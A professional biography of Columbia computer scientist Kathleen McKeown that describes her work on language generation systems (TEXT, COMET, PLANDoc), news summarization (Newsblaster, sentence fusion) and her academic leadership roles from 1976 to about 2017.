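# Kathleen McKeown: a professional biography

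## From comparative literature to a doctorate in language generation, 1976–1982

Kathleen McKeown is a computer scientist who holds the Henry and Gertrude Rothschild chair at Columbia University. She works on getting computers to write and summarize text, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2025. In *Retrospective and Future Views*, the printed version of her acceptance speech, McKeown (2026) divides her research into four areas: language generation, text summarization, social media analysis and the analysis of artwork.

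Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of how computers can analyze and produce human language. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Natural Language Generation*, by Dale, Scott and Di Eugenio, describes understanding and generation as opposite processes. Understanding goes from text or speech to a representation of its meaning, and generation goes from a representation of meaning to text or speech. For example, a program that turns a table of temperatures into a written weather report does language generation, and must decide what to say, in what order and in which words. Text summarization means producing a short text that keeps the main content of one or more longer ones. In the American Philosophical Society's *Oral history transcript Kathleen McKeown* (2024), McKeown counts summarization as generation too, with text rather than data as the input. The Association for Computational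 Linguistics (ACL) is the main international scholarly society for NLP, and much of the research in this biography first appeared at its annual meeting.

### From Brown to Penn

McKeown told the American Philosophical Society that in high school she applied to National Science Foundation summer programs in mathematics and that all of them accepted her, although a teacher had doubted she would get in. She started at Brown University expecting to major in mathematics, and also took literature courses. In one honors mathematics class she thought she was failing, but she got an A. A professor of comparative literature took the time to talk her through that program and became her adviser, and she took her degree in it in 1976. She came to computer science late, through friends who were majoring in it, and remembers taking perhaps one course in her third year and two in her fourth.

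After Brown she worked as a programmer and found the job boring. A friend who had studied linguistics told her about computational linguistics, the older name for much of what is now NLP. In the interview *Andrew Ng with Kathleen McKeown*, she describes spending much of that year in the Brown library, reading on her own and following references from one work to the next. The field combined her interests in language and mathematics, so she applied to a few graduate schools, including the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). She now considers Penn to have been the best place for the subject, but she calls the choice luck because she did not know that when she applied.

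McKeown's curriculum vitae lists a master's degree in 1979 and a doctorate in 1982, both in computer and information science. It also lists an IBM research fellowship, which she won in 1978 and again in 1979.

### Cooperative answers

Her supervisor at Penn was Aravind Joshi, who later received the ACL's first Lifetime Achievement Award. A senior doctoral student mentored McKeown and four other new students, and they all worked on a project to build interfaces that would let people question a database in English and get helpful answers. The group met regularly with linguists, philosophers and psychologists. Much NLP research then consisted of building a theory from one of those fields into a program and seeing whether the program communicated better.

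This line of work was called cooperative question answering. Questions often rest on assumptions, and a literal answer can leave a false one uncorrected. McKeown (1980), in *Paraphrasing Using Given and New Information in a Question-Answer System*, the published form of her master's thesis, gives an example from CO-OP, a system by Joshi's student Jerry Kaplan. Someone asks which users work on projects in oceanography. If the database holds no such projects, "none" is correct but leaves the questioner believing that they exist. CO-OP instead replied that it knew of no projects in oceanography. It could do this with very little knowledge of the world, because it identified the assumption from the question's grammatical form and checked it only when a search found nothing. Another of Joshi's students, Eric Mays, worked on databases whose contents change and on distinguishing possible changes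 from impossible ones.

McKeown's contribution to CO-OP was a paraphraser, which restated the user's question in English before a possibly lengthy search began, so that the user could catch a misreading and try again. She wrote a grammar to produce these restatements, whereas earlier systems had filled slots in templates. She also drew on a distinction that the Penn linguist Ellen Prince studied, between given information (what a speaker assumes the listener already has in mind) and new information. In a question, the new part is what the speaker wants to find out. The paraphraser moved the given part into an opening clause so that the user could see what the question assumed.

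The method also exposed ambiguity in questions such as "Which students read books on computers dating from the '60s?", where either the books or the computers could date from the '60s. The paraphrase began "Assuming that there are books on computers" and specified in parentheses which of the two was meant. If a question had no relative clause or prepositional phrase, the method had nothing to rearrange and could return the question unchanged.

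Bonnie Webber, a specialist in discourse (how sentences connect in a text or conversation), joined the Penn faculty in 1978. When she received the ACL's Lifetime Achievement Award for 2020, the presentation could not take place in person, so an interview by McKeown replaced the usual talk. In the edited version, *Kathy McKeown Interviews Bonnie Webber*, published in 2021, the two recalled their time at Penn. Webber thought that McKeown was the first doctoral student she had met there, and remembered her as Joshi's student, working on answers to definition questions. McKeown remembered Webber's arrival as "a breath of fresh air" and called her "an amazing role model" for a young woman in the department. In her master's thesis, McKeown thanked Webber for comments on its style and content.

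### The TEXT system

For her doctorate, McKeown worked on answering questions that need a paragraph in reply. She told the American Philosophical Society that other researchers were building database interfaces, but that these generally gave short answers. *A Linguist of Algorithms* (Young, 2025), a profile from Columbia's engineering school, describes language generation as an "unpopular" area at the time. The researchers who did work on it had concentrated on grammar and word choice for a message fixed in advance. McKeown's 1982 conference paper, *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation*, addresses the earlier step of deciding what the message should contain and how to arrange it.

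She wrote a program called TEXT to test her answer. It answered questions about how a database is organized, not requests for particular records. Two experiments in the 1970s had shown that people often ask such questions to orient themselves before they request any data. TEXT handled three types of question: requests for a definition ("What is a frigate?"), for available information ("What do you know about submarines?") and for the difference between two things. She tested it on part of an Office of Naval Research database on vehicles and weapons.

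To answer questions, the program needed a description of the database, which McKeown arranged as a hierarchy. Ships and submarines, for example, were both classed as water-going vehicles. Each branch listed the feature that distinguished it (ships travel on the surface, submarines under it) and the database fields associated with that feature, such as draft and displacement for ships.

To answer the question "What is a ship?", one of the worked examples in the 1982 paper, TEXT first selects the region of the hierarchy immediately around the ship, which includes the class above it, the types below it and its attributes. McKeown calls this region the relevant knowledge pool. It contains everything the answer might use, though the answer need not use it all. A question about the difference between two similar things calls for their detailed attributes, while one about two very different things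 calls only for their general classes.

TEXT then chooses a schema, a standard pattern of rhetorical steps that organizes an answer. McKeown found these patterns by examining texts and transcripts. People who define something tend to name the class it belongs to, describe its attributes or parts, compare it with something familiar and give examples, and they rarely do so in random order. She encoded four schemas and tied each to the types of question it suited. A definition can use either of two:

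- The identification schema says what the thing is, allows some description, and then requires at least one example or piece of supporting evidence.
- The constituency schema says what the thing is or describes it, lists its kinds and then discusses each kind in turn.

TEXT chooses between the two schemas by how high the thing being defined sits in the hierarchy. Above a preset level it uses the constituency schema, because broad classes have few attributes of their own but well-described subclasses. It defined a guided projectile, for example, by describing torpedoes and missiles. A ship falls below that level, so TEXT uses the identification schema.

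A schema still leaves a good deal open. After the opening statement there may be several permitted steps, and several facts in the pool that would fit each one. Here TEXT applies focus constraints, rules that use what a text is currently about to choose what can be said next. McKeown built them on a 1979 thesis by Candace Sidner, who had worked out how a speaker may move from one sentence to the next: stay on the same thing, take up something the last sentence introduced, or go back to an earlier topic. Sidner was studying how to interpret expressions such as pronouns, where the speaker has already made the choice. A program that writes has to make the choice itself, so McKeown put the moves in order of preference:

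1. Take up something the last sentence introduced.
2. Otherwise, stay on the current topic.
3. Otherwise, return to an earlier one.

McKeown reasoned that a speaker who passes over a newly mentioned item has to reintroduce it later, and that one who drops a topic early wrongly implies there is nothing left to say about it. If several facts still tie, TEXT chooses the one with the most links to what the last sentence introduced, which keeps related properties together. Her example is a description of a balloon, which reads better when both facts about its color come before both facts about its size.

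The answer about ships has four sentences. The first is "A ship is a water-going vehicle that travels on the surface." The second moves to the newly introduced item, surface travel, and names the database fields related to it, displacement and draft. The third returns to the ship and lists its other attributes, including maximum speed, propulsion, fuel and dimensions. The fourth illustrates those attributes with one ship from the database, with a maximum speed of 29 and a length of 438.

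At this point the answer is still only a formal message. A separate component puts it into words. Steven Bossie, a master's student at Penn, was developing this component using a type of grammar devised by the linguist Martin Kay. It receives the message and a record of what each statement focuses on, which it uses to choose sentence constructions and pronouns.

The focus constraints visibly changed the system's answers. The system uses the same schema for "What is an aircraft carrier?" as for the question about ships, but the first sentence of the answer gives ranges for displacement and length. The next part therefore compares carriers with other ships on those two measures, citing mine warfare ships, with a length of 144, as a contrast. Earlier language generation systems tended to go through knowledge in the order it was stored, while McKeown's method could present the same facts differently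 on different occasions.

TEXT had clear limits, most of which McKeown listed herself. It could not read English, so the user had to type a formula such as "(definition SHIP)". McKeown assumed that someone could add a component to interpret real questions. TEXT covered entities such as ships and missiles but not events, relations or attributes, and it could not explain how a figure in the database came about or what the system itself could do. It did not correct false assumptions in a question, as CO-OP was designed to do, and it treated every user as a casual novice. The definitions of its rhetorical steps would work with another database, but a different kind of application, such as a tutoring program, would need new ones. The prose was stiff and full of field names in capitals. The paper's evidence consists of sample answers, with no trial on readers, so it does not show how much the paragraphs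 would help someone using the database.

### First publications, awards and the book

McKeown's first ACL paper, *Paraphrasing Using Given and New Information in a Question-Answer System* (McKeown, 1979), came from her master's research. She presented the paraphraser at the ACL's annual meeting in La Jolla, California, in June 1979, two months before the date on the thesis of the same name. The field was then small enough for everyone to know everyone. At the first conference she attended, which she places in 1977 or 1979, about a hundred people sat in one room for every session. *Generating Relevant Explanations* (McKeown, 1980), presented at a general conference on artificial intelligence, gave an early account of her doctoral research and addressed questions about database structure.

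According to her curriculum vitae, McKeown's dissertation won the Rubinoff Award for outstanding achievement in a doctoral dissertation in 1982, the year she became an assistant professor at Columbia, and the American Society of Information Science's award for an outstanding dissertation in 1983.

Cambridge University Press published the research as a book, *Text Generation*, in March 1985. McKeown (1985) gives the full theory of schemas and focus, with an appendix of examples of TEXT in operation. Webber believes it was the first volume in the press's series on natural language processing, whose editor-in-chief was Joshi. In the interview with McKeown, Webber still used the book's account of how people answer "What is an X?" as an example of large-scale structure in discourse, the kind of pattern she expected neural networks to learn to recognize.

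## Early years at Columbia and the ACL presidency, 1982–1997

McKeown had several job offers when she finished at Penn, and found it very hard to choose between Columbia and Bell Labs, an industrial research laboratory. She had always expected to go into academia, and she chose Columbia. Its computer science department was new. She told the American Philosophical Society that it hired five people in 1982, which brought the faculty to about thirteen. The department's building was unfinished, so her first office was in electrical engineering.

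McKeown was the only woman on the full-time engineering faculty. At faculty meetings, she recalled, it was "just me and a sea of 100 men". The men in her department were friendly, but she felt out of place, and she worked very hard to show that Columbia had not made a mistake in hiring her. By about 1985 the department had hired a second woman, Gail Kaiser, and McKeown noticed that the men told fewer jokes once there was another woman in the room.

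According to her curriculum vitae, McKeown was an assistant professor at Columbia from 1982, an associate professor from 1987 and a full professor from 1997. She was the first woman to receive tenure in the engineering school. Her curriculum vitae does not give the year, but a career timeline published with an interview (Columbia University, 2014) and her profile at Columbia's Data Science Institute both list it as 1989, two years after her promotion to associate professor.

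Her early research at Columbia addressed one of the limitations of TEXT, which treated every user as a novice. Cécile Paris, one of her first doctoral students, wrote a 1987 thesis on tailoring text to the reader's level of expertise. McKeown's next large system included a schema from that thesis for explaining processes.

### COMET: text and pictures

McKeown built COMET (Coordinated Multimedia Explanation Testbed) with her department colleague Steven Feiner and a team of students. COMET produced illustrated instructions for maintaining and repairing equipment, and much of the work concerned a portable US Army radio. *Coordinating Text and Graphics in Explanation Generation* (Feiner and McKeown, 1990) describes how the system selected what to put into words and what to draw.

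An expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, first worked out what might be wrong with the radio and which tests would help. The user then asked for an explanation from a menu. A content planner chose a schema, much as TEXT had done, and drew up a description of everything the explanation had to convey, without regard to medium. Next, a component called the media coordinator labeled each piece of the description for text, for pictures or for both. It followed these rules:

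| Type of information | Medium |
|---|---|
| Location | Pictures only |
| Physical attributes, such as size | Pictures only |
| Simple actions | Both |
| Compound actions | Both |
| Conditions ("if ... then") | Text for the connecting words, both for the actions |
| Abstract actions | Text only |

The rules came from earlier literature and from experiments with hand-made displays for radio repair. Some used only text or only pictures, some repeated everything in both, and others divided the information between the two in various ways. Readers preferred to get certain information once, in the medium that suited it, and much preferred sentences that ended where a picture ended. Feiner and McKeown call the experiments informal and give no figures, so the rules are a reasonable starting point rather than a tested result.

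For clearing the radio's display, COMET generated the text "Press the CLR button. This will cause the display to clear." The picture shows the button's location, which the text omits, by centering the button's panel, highlighting the button and dimming what surrounds it. An arrow shows the pushing action. Only the text states that pressing the button clears the display. The choice of verb depended on the object, and a slider would have required "push" or "move".

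COMET could divide content between text and graphics at a finer level than a whole sentence or picture. For example, one step in replacing a battery was to remove a cover plate by loosening its screws and pulling it off. COMET stated the overall goal only in text and presented the two actions in both media. Because the graphics program received the whole description, including the parts meant only for text, it could detect that the two actions served one goal, and it drew a single composite picture instead of two.

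Making sentences and pictures end together was harder because each medium has limits. If a picture contains too many objects, they become too small to see, and a sentence with a verb such as "put" cannot end before giving both an object and a place. Feiner and McKeown proposed that the text and graphics programs each record their tentative decisions where the other could read them, but this was still a plan in 1990. The paper describes the coordinator as "more of a dictator than a coordinator", because the two programs could not yet reject its assignments.

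McKeown and Feiner shared two prizes in 1990 for COMET. A paper on the system received the best paper award at an IEEE conference on applications of artificial intelligence, and a video about it won the American Society for Training and Development's award for research on instructional technology.

### PLANDoc: many facts in few sentences

COMET produced its sentences with FUF, a program by McKeown's doctoral student Michael Elhadad. She used FUF again in PLANDoc, a system for telephone companies that Columbia developed with Bellcore (Bell Communications Research). *Practical Issues in Automatic Documentation Generation* (McKeown, Kukich and Shaw, 1994) reports that about 1,000 engineers at eight telephone companies planned where and when to install new cable and equipment, and produced some 15,000 studies of telephone routes a year. A Bellcore program computed the cheapest plan for the next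 twenty years. The engineer then tried changes, called refinements, and recommended a final plan to management.

Engineers seldom had time to write down their reasons, but auditors and regulators increasingly wanted them. Pacific Bell had recently agreed in a settlement to improve its documentation instead of paying customers an $80 million rebate. The planning program already kept a cryptic record of each session, which PLANDoc turned into a one- or two-page report.

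The team began by interviewing engineers, managers and auditors. Novices often ran what they called "bozo" refinements to get a feel for the process, and did not want them in a report. Experienced engineers sometimes ran a refinement they knew to be inferior to show later that they had tried it. PLANDoc therefore let the engineer choose which refinements to include. It also prompted for notes, because many decisions depended on information the planning program lacked, such as company strategy. A retired planning engineer, Jim Phillips, wrote sample reports for the team to use as models.

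The record of a session could contain dozens of similar facts, and one sentence for each would have made a tedious report. Shaw, in *Conciseness through Aggregation in Text Generation*, sets out the method that PLANDoc used to combine them. James Shaw, then at Columbia, illustrates it with four messages from one refinement. Each records the activation of a type of equipment in one service area:

| Equipment | Area | Quarter of 1994 |
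|---|---|---|
| ALL-DLC | 3134 | Third |
| DLC | 3130 | First |
| DSS-DLC | 3208 | Third |
| DLC | 3122 | First |

The program combines the messages in four steps:

1. **Sorting.** For each column, the program subtracts the number of different values from the number of messages. There are two dates, three types of equipment and four areas, so the scores are 2 for date, 1 for equipment and 0 for area. It sorts by the lowest score first and the highest last. The last sort has the most influence on the final order, so messages with the same date end up together.
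2. **Merging.** It merges neighboring messages that differ in only one respect. The two DLC messages differ only in area, so they become one message with two areas. The third-quarter messages differ in both equipment and area. Merging them would wrongly suggest that both types of equipment went to both areas.
3. **Deleting repetition.** When it joins messages in one sentence, it leaves out words they share, such as "this refinement activated".
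4. **Breaking sentences.** It always joins the first two messages, and adds another only if the same attributes change again. Here the equipment, area and date all change between the first message and the second, but the date stays the same in the third. Shaw reasoned that readers would expect a new date at that point and might stumble, so the program starts a new sentence.

The result is two sentences instead of four. The first covers DLC in areas 3122 and 3130 and ALL-DLC in area 3134, and the second covers DSS-DLC in area 3208.

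Reports also had to vary their phrasing. The team identified 31 types of message in the sample reports, and the first version of the program could express some of them in more than 150 ways. Combining so many phrasings with so many ways of joining messages was unmanageable, so the team limited most types to four active sentence forms and their passive counterparts. This left enough variety to keep the text readable, but some forms still did not combine well. For example, an active sentence could list several strategies and the areas for each, while the passive version came out garbled.

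McKeown and colleagues expected planners to start using PLANDoc in the fall of 1994 and postponed a full evaluation until then. Their paper therefore shows that the method produced usable sentences from real planning data, but does not show whether the reports saved engineers time or satisfied auditors. Bellcore and Columbia later adapted PLANDoc's components for two more report generators, FLOWDoc and ZEDDoc.

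### Learning word combinations from text

PLANDoc's phrasings were limited partly because a synonym could work in one phrase and sound awkward in another. English speakers say "strong tea", not "powerful tea", although both are grammatical. Linguists call such habitual combinations collocations. Earlier language generation systems had either ignored them or relied on someone to enter them by hand.

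Frank Smadja, who completed his doctorate with McKeown in 1991, developed a program called Xtract to find collocations automatically. It used statistics to search large text collections for words that occurred together in regular patterns, but it also turned up pairs that merely reflected quirks of the collection. A later version added a parser, a program that analyzes grammatical structure, to discard many of these false finds and label the remaining pairs with the grammatical relation between the words. Smadja and McKeown put the collocations into the dictionary of a language generator called COOK, which used them to choose words that go together. Their examples came from banking and the stock market.

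Smadja and McKeown then turned to translating collocations, which are often wrong when translated word for word. *Translating Collocations for Use in Bilingual Lexicons* (Smadja and McKeown, 1994) introduced Champollion, a program that took a list of collocations in one language and found their translations using statistics from a collection of texts in two languages. *Translating Collocations for Bilingual Lexicons* (McKeown, Smadja and Hatzivassiloglou, 1996) gave a full account. The program could match a collocation with a translation of a different length, such as "stock market" with the French word "bourse". It also matched "make a decision" with the French phrase that literally means "take a decision".

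McKeown and her coauthors tested Champollion on three years of Hansard, the English and French record of debates in the Canadian Parliament. They had it translate 300 collocations for each year, and on average 73 percent of the translations were correct. That was good enough for drafting a bilingual dictionary, but someone would still have had to check the entries. Another doctoral student, Pascale Fung, worked with McKeown on finding translations of technical terms in texts that matched less closely.

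McKeown's group kept using older methods alongside statistical ones during these years. PLANDoc relied on a grammar and sentence forms that its developers wrote by hand after studying sample reports. The statistical work automated one part of the job, finding which words go together, which was too large to do by hand.

### Offices in the ACL

McKeown arranged for the ACL to hold its 24th annual meeting at Columbia in June 1986, and taught a tutorial there on language generation. Her curriculum vitae lists attendance of about 500, five times the number she remembered from her first conference less than a decade earlier. She noted that holding the meeting on campus let Columbia's students attend easily and brought the university national recognition.

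McKeown became vice president of the ACL in 1991 and then president. Columbia University and Young date the presidency to 1992, while her curriculum vitae lists 1992–1993. The president heads the executive committee, which runs the society, and chairs the society's business meeting. McKeown gave her presidential address, "Issues for NL: An Evening of Video Entertainment", after dinner at the 1992 annual meeting at the University of Delaware.

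She served on the ACL's nominating committee from 1993 to 1995 and as its secretary-treasurer from 1995 to 1997. She told the American Philosophical Society that an earlier secretary-treasurer had made a point of including young newcomers, which helped her feel that she had joined a community. The field had also always had more women than she found in Columbia's engineering school.

McKeown also served on the executive council of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and was one of two program chairs for its 1991 conference.

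### The University Senate and national awards

McKeown chaired the Columbia University Senate's Commission on the Status of Women from 1991 to 1994 and remained a member until 1996. She was also a senator from 1992 to 1994. By her account, the commission's main project was parental leave. Columbia offered only a six-week disability leave, which did not help someone who had a child in the summer.

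The campaign took three years. The commission compared Columbia with similar universities, circulated a policy Harvard had just adopted, and argued its case at repeated senate meetings. It met much hostility at first. A new university president then suggested persuading individual schools to act on their own. Arts and Sciences, whose dean supported the idea, went first, and the other schools began to compete. McKeown thought engineering was next, under its dean, Zvi Galil. She called the result "a tremendous achievement" at a university that rarely changed its policies.

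She also received two five-year awards from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research. The Presidential Young Investigator Award, in 1985, supported promising scientists and engineers early in their academic careers. The Faculty Award for Women, in 1991, recognized women with established records in university research and teaching. In 1994 the AAAI elected her a fellow, an honor for significant contributions to artificial intelligence, usually sustained over at least ten years.

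## News summarization, the department chair and the Data Science Institute, 1997–2018

In 1997, the year she became a full professor, McKeown submitted her first proposal on text summarization to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Young describes the field then as "entirely unexplored", which is an exaggeration.

### Summarization before 1997

Almost forty years earlier, H. P. Luhn of IBM had programmed a computer to produce abstracts of technical papers and magazine articles. *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958) describes his method. The program used the frequency and distribution of words to score each word and then each sentence, and printed the highest-scoring sentences as an "auto-abstract". In their survey of the field, *Automatic Summarization* (2011), Nenkova and McKeown call Luhn's paper "seminal".

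Researchers call this approach extraction because it copies whole sentences from the source. In *Generating Natural Language Summaries from Multiple On-Line Sources*, Radev and McKeown list many examples of this work from before 1998, including commercial programs from Apple and Microsoft and an ACL workshop in 1997. They also note the approach's weaknesses. An extracted sentence might begin with "he" without identifying the person. In one comparison, evaluators preferred the first sentence or two of a news article to a statistical summary of it.

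*Generating Summaries of Multiple News Articles* (1995), which McKeown wrote with her doctoral student Dragomir Radev, described SUMMONS, a system that wrote briefings on terrorist attacks. Other programs picked out facts from each article, such as the victims and the type of attack, and entered them in a template. SUMMONS then compared the templates and wrote a paragraph. If two news agencies gave different casualty figures, it reported both and attributed each to its source. It could not cover a new subject until someone had written new templates and rules for filling them.

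Young's description better fits multi-document summarization, which produces one summary from several texts about the same event or subject. Radev and McKeown found only a few early attempts at it besides their own. One displayed extracted sentences from two articles side by side.

### Newsblaster

Newsblaster, which McKeown's group put online in late 2001, summarized each day's news on any subject and needed no templates. Evans, Klavans and McKeown, in *Columbia Newsblaster*, divide its work into six phases:

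1. It downloaded pages from news sites, about 30 of them each day.
2. It separated the text of each article from advertisements and links.
3. It grouped articles on the same event. A typical day produced about 100 groups, and a major story could have more than fifty articles.
4. It wrote a summary of each group.
5. It assigned each event to one of six broad news categories.
6. It built a web page with the summaries and links to the original articles.

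Newsblaster used two programs to produce its summaries. If the articles in a group were very similar, it used MultiGen, which merged sentences. Otherwise it used DEMS, which extracted them. McKeown, Barzilay and colleagues explain in *Columbia's Newsblaster* that another program edited the summary to give a person's full name and a description at the first mention and only the last name afterwards, which usually shortened the summary.

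By 2003 readers could compare summaries of the same event from different countries' news media. The group was also adding other languages, and Newsblaster translated foreign articles into English before grouping them. Machine translations were often ungrammatical, so when sentences had similar content, DEMS preferred one from an English article. To find the article on a foreign web page, Evans and colleagues trained a program to recognize article text from 34 features, such as the share of punctuation and the number of links. When it used rules learned from English pages, only 38 percent of what it marked as article text on Russian pages was correct. Training it on Russian pages raised the figure to 91 percent.

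### Sentence fusion

MultiGen first sorted sentences from different articles about an event into themes, which were groups of sentences with roughly the same content. An average set of nine articles produced at least 20 themes, but a summary rarely had more than seven sentences. The program therefore ranked the themes by how many sentences they contained, how similar those sentences were and how important they seemed in their original articles. It put the chosen themes in roughly chronological order and wrote one sentence for each.

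*Sentence Fusion for Multidocument News Summarization* (2005), by Regina Barzilay and McKeown, describes how to build a new sentence from the parts that several sentences in a theme share. Copying one of those sentences would have been simpler, but it would also have included details that only one article reported. Barzilay had completed a doctorate with McKeown in 2003 and had since moved to MIT.

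One of their examples uses three reports of a clash. In the first, an Israeli army spokeswoman says that Palestinians fired an antitank missile at a bulldozer. In the second, militants fire machine guns and antitank missiles at a bulldozer that is building an embankment. In the third, a commander says that troops came under fire while using bulldozers to build an embankment. Keeping only the words common to the first two sentences gives "the, fired, antitank, at, a, bulldozer", which is not a sentence and does not identify who fired. Fusion works as follows:

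1. The program converts each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. "Fired", for example, has links to who fired, what they fired and the target. The tree ignores word order, and the program turns passive sentences into active ones, so that differently built sentences become easy to compare.
2. It compares the trees in pairs and looks for the matching with the highest total score. Identical words and synonyms score 1, paraphrases 0.5 and unrelated words −0.1, with a small bonus for matching grammatical links. Phrases can match in part. "Antitank missile" and "machine gun and antitank missile" have two words in common and the longer phrase has five, so they score 2/5, or 0.4.
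3. It takes the sentence most similar to the others as a base, which here is the second report. It records alternative wordings from the other sentences, and adds a missing phrase only if at least half the sentences in the theme contain it.
4. It cuts parts of the base that the other sentences lack, if the rest can stand without them. Here it removes the words "the clash erupted" and a phrase about protecting Israeli forces.
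5. It generates up to 20,000 possible sentences from what remains and scores them with a language model, in this case statistics on three-word sequences in 60 megabytes of news. The lowest score wins.

| Possible sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Palestinians fired antitank missiles at while using a bulldozer. | 7.04 |
| Palestinian militants fired machine guns and antitank missiles at a bulldozer. | 5.86 |
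| Palestinians fired an antitank missile at a bulldozer. | 4.25 |

The model's selection was good here, but its scores did not reliably show whether a sentence was grammatical. A garbled version, in which the Palestinians fired at a bulldozer "to build a new embankment", scored 5.46, better than the correct sentence about machine guns.

Barzilay and McKeown tested fusion on 100 themes from Newsblaster. One person wrote a reference sentence for each theme, and a judge compared other versions with it clause by clause. In the table, precision is the share of a version's content that also appears in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's content that the version includes. The judge also rated grammar from 1 to 3.

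| Version | Precision | Recall | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by a second person | 98% | 94% | 2.9 |
| Fusion | 65% | 72% | 2.3 |
| Fusion without paraphrases | 63% | 64% | 2.4 |
| Base sentence, unchanged | 41% | 67% | 3.0 |
| Shortest sentence in the theme | 52% | 38% | 3.0 |

Fusion selected content better than copying did, but its sentences were clearly less grammatical. The test was somewhat easier than daily use because it left out themes whose sentences had too little in common for a person to write a reference sentence. Such themes were a problem, since an earlier evaluation had found that only about half the sentences the program grouped together were truly similar.

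These scores are now out of date. Barzilay and McKeown traced 42 grammatical mistakes and found that in 33 of them the language model had ranked a bad sentence above a good one. They expected better models to help. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language, have since made fluent sentences routine.

Some of the other errors were factual. In one theme, about a grenade attack on a church in Pakistan, one article reported five people killed and another reported that police had detained six. The paraphrase dictionary wrongly listed "five" and "six" as equivalent, so the fused sentence gave the death toll as six. Newsblaster once merged sentences about two medical studies and credited one study with the other's finding on dementia. Factual errors remain a problem in LLM summaries, although they arise differently.

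### The 2005 user study

In *Do Summaries Help?* (2005), McKeown, Passonneau and colleagues tested whether summaries are useful to readers, which comparing them with a reference does not show. The 45 participants, mostly university students, wrote 138 reports. For each report, the participant had 30 minutes to gather facts that answered three questions about a news topic. The four topics were the Geneva Accord (an unofficial Israeli-Palestinian peace plan), Hurricane Ivan, fighting in the Iraqi city of Najaf and attacks by Chechen separatists. Each topic came with about forty articles in four groups, and only about half the articles contained answers.

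Thirteen participants had the articles without summaries. Eleven had one-sentence summaries similar to those on commercial news sites at the time, with the first sentence of each article and a single sentence for each group of articles. The other 21 had summaries of about 200 words, generated by Newsblaster for one topic and written by hired writers for another.

The researchers first tried to write ideal reports to mark against, but each took them two days. They instead used the Pyramid method, which two of them, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau, had introduced the year before. It weights each fact by the number of other participants who included it. A report's score is its total weight divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts. If the two highest weights are 10 and 8, a report with two facts weighted 10 and 2 scores 12/18, or 0.67. *Is Summary Useful or Not?*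 (2023) still lists the method as a viable framework for human evaluation.

| Participants had | Mean score, all topics | Mean score without Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 0.393 | 0.335 |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.398 | 0.376 |
| Newsblaster summaries | 0.438 | 0.427 |
| Human summaries | 0.439 | 0.403 |

Across all four topics, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.376). The researchers then dropped the Geneva topic. They had noticed that its articles included more editorials and less hard news, and one participant complained that few of them were relevant. Without it, reports written with Newsblaster summaries were significantly better than those written from articles alone. No other pair of conditions differed significantly.

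McKeown and colleagues concluded that the answer to the question in their title was "clearly yes". The report scores support a weaker conclusion, because the result depends on removing a topic after the first analysis, and Newsblaster summaries did not reliably outperform a single extracted sentence. That comparison was also uneven, because people with one-sentence summaries saw the list of articles on the same page, while those with Newsblaster summaries had to click to reach it.

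The participants' use of the summaries is more convincing. They attributed 8 percent of their facts to summaries when they had single sentences, 17 percent when they had Newsblaster summaries and 27 percent when they had human summaries. They were also more likely to think Newsblaster was better than an ordinary web search. The study did not test sentence fusion, because all its Newsblaster summaries consisted of extracted sentences.

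### Department chair and vice dean

McKeown also chaired Columbia's computer science department during this period. She was its first female chair, according to *Kathleen McKeown*, a page on the Columbia community wiki WikiCU. Columbia's pages give different dates for her term. Her curriculum vitae lists her as chair from 1997 to 2002 and as acting chair from July to December 2003. Her homepage and *Kathleen R. McKeown*, a page on the university's commencement site, both give 1998–2003.

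As chair she mentored all the junior faculty and advised new lecturers on teaching as classes grew. She also supported two colleagues who were thinking of leaving, Luis Gravano for Google and Shree Nayar for Stanford, and both stayed. From 1999 to 2004 she sat on the board of the Computing Research Association, which represents computing research departments and laboratories in North America, and was its secretary for the last three years.

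The Association for Computing Machinery made McKeown a fellow in 2003. She has held the Henry and Gertrude Rothschild professorship since 2005. She had been president of the Association for Computational Linguistics in the early 1990s, and in 2008 she was general chair of its annual conference.

In 2010, Columbia students gave her the university's Great Teacher Award, and she received the Anita Borg Woman of Vision Award for Innovation for her work on text summarization. That same year, a paper on extracting social networks from novels, which she wrote with her doctoral student David Elson, won the ACL's best student paper award. The ACL chose her as a founding fellow in 2011, according to her curriculum vitae, or in 2012, according to her homepage.

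She then became vice dean for research in the engineering school. Her curriculum vitae dates the post to 2011–2012, while the commencement page gives 2010–2012. Her homepage gives only its length, two years.

### The Data Science Institute

The institute began as Columbia's entry in a competition. In 2011 Mayor Michael Bloomberg invited universities to propose a new engineering campus that would diversify New York City's economy and create technology jobs. Columbia News' *Columbia's Proposed Institute for Data Sciences and Engineering in Manhattanville* (2011) describes a plan for an institute on the campus the university was building in West Harlem. WikiCU credits McKeown with considerable work on the proposal. Cornell University and Israel's Technion won the $100 million contest that December, but the city also helped other entrants fund their plans, as the Associated Press reported in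 *Columbia U plans new Institute for Data Sciences* (2012).

Bloomberg and Columbia's president, Lee Bollinger, announced an agreement on July 30, 2012. The student news site Bwog published the city's press release, which sets out the terms:

- The city would provide up to $15 million in benefits, including cheaper energy transmission and partial debt forgiveness, if Columbia met targets for hiring and space.
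- Columbia would contribute at least $80 million in private investment.
- It would fit out 44,000 square feet in existing buildings by August 2016.
- It would hire 30 faculty members in the first phase and expected to reach 75 by 2030.

The city forecast $3.9 billion in economic activity over thirty years, partly from 170 new companies. Columbia also had an academic reason for the institute, because researchers in many fields had begun to collect more data than they knew how to analyze. McKeown, the institute's first director, wanted to give them somewhere to find help. "The availability of massive amounts of data is changing the way research is done", she said in Columbia Magazine's *NYC Awards Columbia $15 Million for New Data-Science Institute*. The institute started with five areas: new media, smart cities, health, cybersecurity and finance. Patricia Culligan, a professor of civil engineering,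 was McKeown's deputy.

McKeown led hiring discussions and advised the engineering school on candidates. Her curriculum vitae lists 30 faculty hired under the contract with the city. Columbia Engineering's 2017 announcement, *Data Science Institute Transitions to University-wide Research Center*, gives the number as more than 30, including 20 in engineering, so Columbia met its first target. By then the institute had a master's program in data science and involved more than 200 faculty and researchers from 11 schools.

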